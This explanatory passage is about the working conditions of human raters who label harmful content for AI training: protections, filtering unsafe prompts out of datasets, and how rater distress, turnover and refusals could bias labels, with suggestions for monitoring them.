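Developers and suppliers can reduce the risk from harmful material by warning applicants about it before hiring them, letting raters refuse particular material without losing pay, and limiting how long anyone works on it. Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that guarantees fair pay, an employment contract, and breaks and psychological support for people exposed to harmful content. Freelance raters usually have none of the protections of employees. Content moderators, who face similar material on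 social media, have formed an international union alliance with members in Kenya, Turkey and Colombia, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025).

A developer can also keep harmful material away from human raters altogether. Nvidia removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses from HelpSteer3 before its raters saw them, so a reward model trained on the dataset learns little about how to handle such requests. AI raters can take over some of the reading, as they did in Constitutional AI.

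Distress could affect the labels in either direction. Someone who reads violent text every day may get used to it and flag less, while someone who is frightened may flag harmless answers on the same subject. Turnover could also affect the labels, even if no rater's judgement changes. For example, if half of a pool catches 95% of harmful answers and the other half catches 60%, the average is 77.5%. If half of the more sensitive raters then find the work unbearable and leave, and their replacements resemble the less sensitive group, the average falls to about 69%. Developers that recruit people for their sensitivity have good reason to find out whether raters who are better at recognising harm are also more likely to quit, which is not known.

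Letting raters refuse material has a similar side effect, because the remaining judgements come from people who can tolerate it. A developer should therefore record who skips what, and pass those items to other raters who have shown they recognise the same kind of harm. Every month, it could also ask the whole pool to rate a small set of answers already labelled as harmful or harmless. A rise in misses or false alarms would show that the pool had changed, and talking to raters, including those who were leaving, could help explain why.
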